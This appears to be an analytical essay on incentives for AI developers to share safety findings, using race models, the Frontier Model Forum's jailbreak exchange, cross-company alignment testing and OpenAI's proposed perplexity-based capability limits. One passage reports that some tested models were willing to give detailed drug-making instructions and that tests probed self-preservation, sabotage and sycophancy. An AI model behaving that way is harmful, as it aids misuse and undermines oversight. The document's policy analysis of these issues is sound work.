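In general, pooling leaves a gap of (1 − t)c. A shared method that cuts the cost by a fraction h leaves (1 − h)c, and the two together leave (1 − t)(1 − h)c. But the method does more to encourage precautions. When half of all earnings are pooled, a developer that takes precautions loses 7.5, because its share of the pool also shrinks. With the shared method it loses 5. If both developers are careful, each earns 90 with or without pooling, and 95 with the shared method.

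Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where safety lowers a team's chance of winning, allows the same comparison. If a shared method reduces that handicap by two-thirds, the race is mathematically equivalent to one where µ, the range of capabilities, is three times as large. The table shows the probability of disaster when µ is 1 and losers get nothing unless the teams pool the prize.

| Teams | What they know about capabilities | No sharing | Pooling two-thirds of the prize | Method that cuts the handicap by two-thirds |
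|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 30% |
| Five | Nothing | 80% | 72% | 40% |
| Five | Everyone's | 83% | 77% | 54% |

With five teams, sharing the method has a much larger effect than pooling, because every team gets the method's full benefit while each loser gets only a fifth of a pool. A formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) makes a team's expected payoff in this model proportional to expected safety. For five teams that know nothing about capabilities, that payoff is 0.04 without sharing, 0.056 with pooling and 0.12 with the method shared. Developers who do not yet know who will lead therefore have a selfish reason to agree to share methods.

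### Who pays for a finding

Someone has to produce the method first. Suppose it costs 6 to develop, and both developers intend to take precautions, so each earns 90 without it. The method would save each of them 5. Neither will develop it only for its own use, although together they would save 10. If they split the cost, each has a net gain of 2.

A developer that pays the 6 alone and gives the method away ends up with 89, while its rival gets 95 without paying anything. This is altruism as Bowles defines it, because the developer loses 1 and the average rises from 90 to 92. If half of all earnings were pooled, the two would end up with 90.5 and 93.5, so even a selfish developer would gain by paying for the research. The two kinds of sharing can therefore support each other, because shared methods make precautions cheaper and pooled earnings repay part of what the inventor spent.

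### What developers share now

The main channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a subcommittee hearing that it has six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks from advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

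- flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks" that get past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

A shared list of jailbreaks reduces the work of being careful, much as the method in the example does, because each company can fix flaws it did not have to find. According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The update does not give the number of exchanges or each company's contribution, so outsiders cannot tell whether some members mostly use what others share.

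OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct exchange in 2025, when each tested the other's public models. The simulated scenarios involved misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

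Mutual testing reduces free riding because each company does work for the other and gets work in return. A company also finds it harder to ignore results that a competitor has published. But the results mostly concern particular models, which developers soon replace, while a good testing method can stay useful for longer.

Anyone can use published research, including companies that publish little themselves. Anthropic describes a study in which its research fellows and staff of Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. The researchers were looking for contradictions and gaps in the written principles that developers use to train their models, and any of the four companies can use such results to revise its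 own principles.

Some studies have authors from rival companies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. It introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Developers could use this to learn why training makes some models misbehave, instead of only correcting the behavior afterward.

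### Reporting to governments

Laws mostly require AI developers to report to governments, not to each other. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025 both require developers of the most capable models to report certain serious incidents to public authorities. Neither requires them to share their safety methods with competitors, and other developers learn about a reported incident only if someone passes the information on.

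The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends keeping information sharing among companies separate from incident reporting to regulators. The Forum argues that companies will share less with each other if doing so can trigger a duty to report. This concern is reasonable for near misses and early warnings, which a company could easily keep to itself. But the Forum represents the companies that would have to report, and it favors narrow definitions of a reportable incident. A government that relied only on voluntary sharing would learn only what developers chose to tell it.

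### The proposal for common limits

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers adopt a common limit on how capable their models may become. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for basing the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning (lower is better). Pachocki published the company's own figures and acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

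Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would agree on how to evaluate new models, how to challenge the safety arguments for them and what to disclose. They would also commit not to cross a limit until the ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out. Further limits would follow. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, gave the company's broader case for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that each increase in capability would require safeguards first.

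Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, this makes each next piece of text about as uncertain as a coin toss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, OpenAI's models would pass through Pachocki's range in about seven weeks, so developers would have to agree on a limit and a way to check it well before the models reached that range.

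On December 4, Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers the measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it leaves out what models learn in reinforcement learning, companies could manipulate it, and a limit would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

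Past progress supports this criticism. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became much more capable. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If this also holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity alone could at most halve the speed of progress.

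The companies' scores are also hard to compare. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage with the same total error of 100 units. If one splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 160, their errors per token are 0.80 and 0.63. The second looks much closer to any limit, as Davidmanheim warns. Measuring the error per character on the same text would remove this distortion, but a company could still train its model on material that resembled the test.

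So far, each company has shared figures about its own progress and offered to develop common standards. Neither has offered rivals money or its training methods. The limit would work more like monogamy than like food sharing, because it would hold back whichever developer was ahead without transferring anything to the others. If precautions delay a careful developer by four months and its rival must wait at the limit for six, the careful developer can catch up, as long as the rival actually waits.

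### Does knowing a rival's position help?

Publishing scores could make a race more dangerous if no agreement to slow down follows. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams run a higher risk of disaster when everyone's capabilities are public. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players took more risks when they were behind, so a published score could also lead a trailing developer to take more risks.

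A model by Fudenberg and Koh, described by Gan, gives a reason to publish. Two firms choose how fast to advance toward a rising safety threshold, and both face the same risk of disaster. They race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, probably because neither can tell whether the other is doing so.

The models differ in whether firms can respond to each other over time. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, so information about rivals can only change how they race. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can use the same information to check that their rivals are also holding back. Publishing perplexity is therefore more useful as part of an agreement on limits than by itself.

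### Could safety findings speed up the race?

Some safety findings also make models more useful, and developers can use what they save on precautions to go faster. Gan's threshold for delay can illustrate the second problem. A racing lab waits another month only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If the hazard is 0.24 when the lab goes ahead now and 0.12 when it waits a month, the lab waits. If a shared finding halves both figures, waiting lowers the hazard by only 0.06, so the lab goes ahead at once. The finding lets the lab go ahead a month sooner but leaves the hazard it accepts at 0.12.

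In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a shared method lets teams get more safety for the same loss of competitive position. Teams give up as much of that position as before, and so become safer, until they are completely safe. Methods that make precautions easier are therefore more likely to reduce risk than methods that make haste less dangerous. The same finding can do both. A better automatic monitor, for example, makes careful testing easier, but it can also lead a company to release a model without that testing.

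*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines how cheaper inputs to AI development, such as computing power, affect safety. The effect depends on whether more computing power raises safety or performance faster. Helping one developer can improve safety if that developer is much more safety-conscious than the others, but can often be harmful if it is only somewhat more safety-conscious. If the same holds for findings that improve both safety and performance, sharing them only with a slightly more careful ally could make the race more dangerous.

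The Forum tries to prevent such side effects by restricting how members may use the information they receive. Its issue brief lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, such as improving defenses against known attacks. A company may also use the information to create training examples that correct a known safety gap. These rules are easiest to apply to a list of attacks. If engineers learned a better training method for safety, it would be much harder to stop them from using the idea elsewhere.

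### Keeping an advantage

Companies may withhold findings that give them an advantage. Suppose two careful developers bear a cost of 10 each, and one finds a method that halves it. That developer is ahead by 5 until it shares the method. If this lead raises its chance of winning a prize of 200 by 10 percentage points, secrecy is worth 20. If sharing would reduce its rival's chance of a ruinous accident by 12 percentage points, and the developer would lose 100 in such an accident, sharing is worth only 12, so the developer keeps the method secret.

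If the developers had agreed to pool half the prize, secrecy would be worth 10 and sharing would be the better choice. Developers may also accept a weaker form of sharing more easily. A company that does not want to publish a finding might still share it confidentially with a few other developers, because they can fix the problem before the public or attackers learn about it. The Forum already allows this.

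### Competition law

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, but it affects some kinds of safety sharing more than others. In 2014, the US antitrust agencies said that sharing information about cyber threats, if properly designed, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Forum's sharing of information about jailbreaks and threats is similar, and the Forum has set up legal and technical protections to keep it within the law.

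A joint limit on capability is harder to defend, because companies would be agreeing not to offer customers a better product. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies could adopt the limits individually. This may reduce the legal risk, but a company that limits itself whatever its rivals do could lose the race. If its promise depends on theirs, the arrangement again looks like an agreement between competitors. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would solve both problems.

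### Voluntary sharing and the compliance the models assume

Altman presents the discussion of perplexity as a way to carry out the White House Accord, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding," while Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start."

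Only the reporting laws carry legal penalties. The accord, the Forum's agreement, mutual testing and published research are voluntary, and the common limits are still a proposal. Bowles and colleagues assume that everyone in a group follows its sharing rule. Foragers come closer to full compliance than AI developers do, because neighbors can see a carcass and ridicule or shun a hunter who keeps it. A company's rivals may never learn of a discovery it keeps secret, so they cannot punish it for the secrecy.

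However, cheating does less damage when developers share findings than when people share food. In the 2003 simulation, non-altruists who hid a tenth of their payoffs could cancel the protection that sharing gave to altruists. Suppose that two careful developers each bear a cost of 10, and each has a different finding that lowers the cost by 3 for any developer that has it. If both share, each bears 4. If only one shares, it bears 7 and its rival bears 4. The developer that shared is 3 behind its rival, but its cost is the same as if neither had shared, so it is harmed only to the extent that its position in the race matters.

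The Forum could exclude members that never contribute, much as foragers can shun a man who does not share. So far it has shared findings only among its members, which gives companies a reason to join and take part. But withholding safety findings from a developer, unlike withholding food, leaves no more for the others, and it makes an accident at that developer more likely. xAI, for example, signed the White House Accord but is not a member of the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies, which would make those companies safer but give them less reason to contribute findings of their own.
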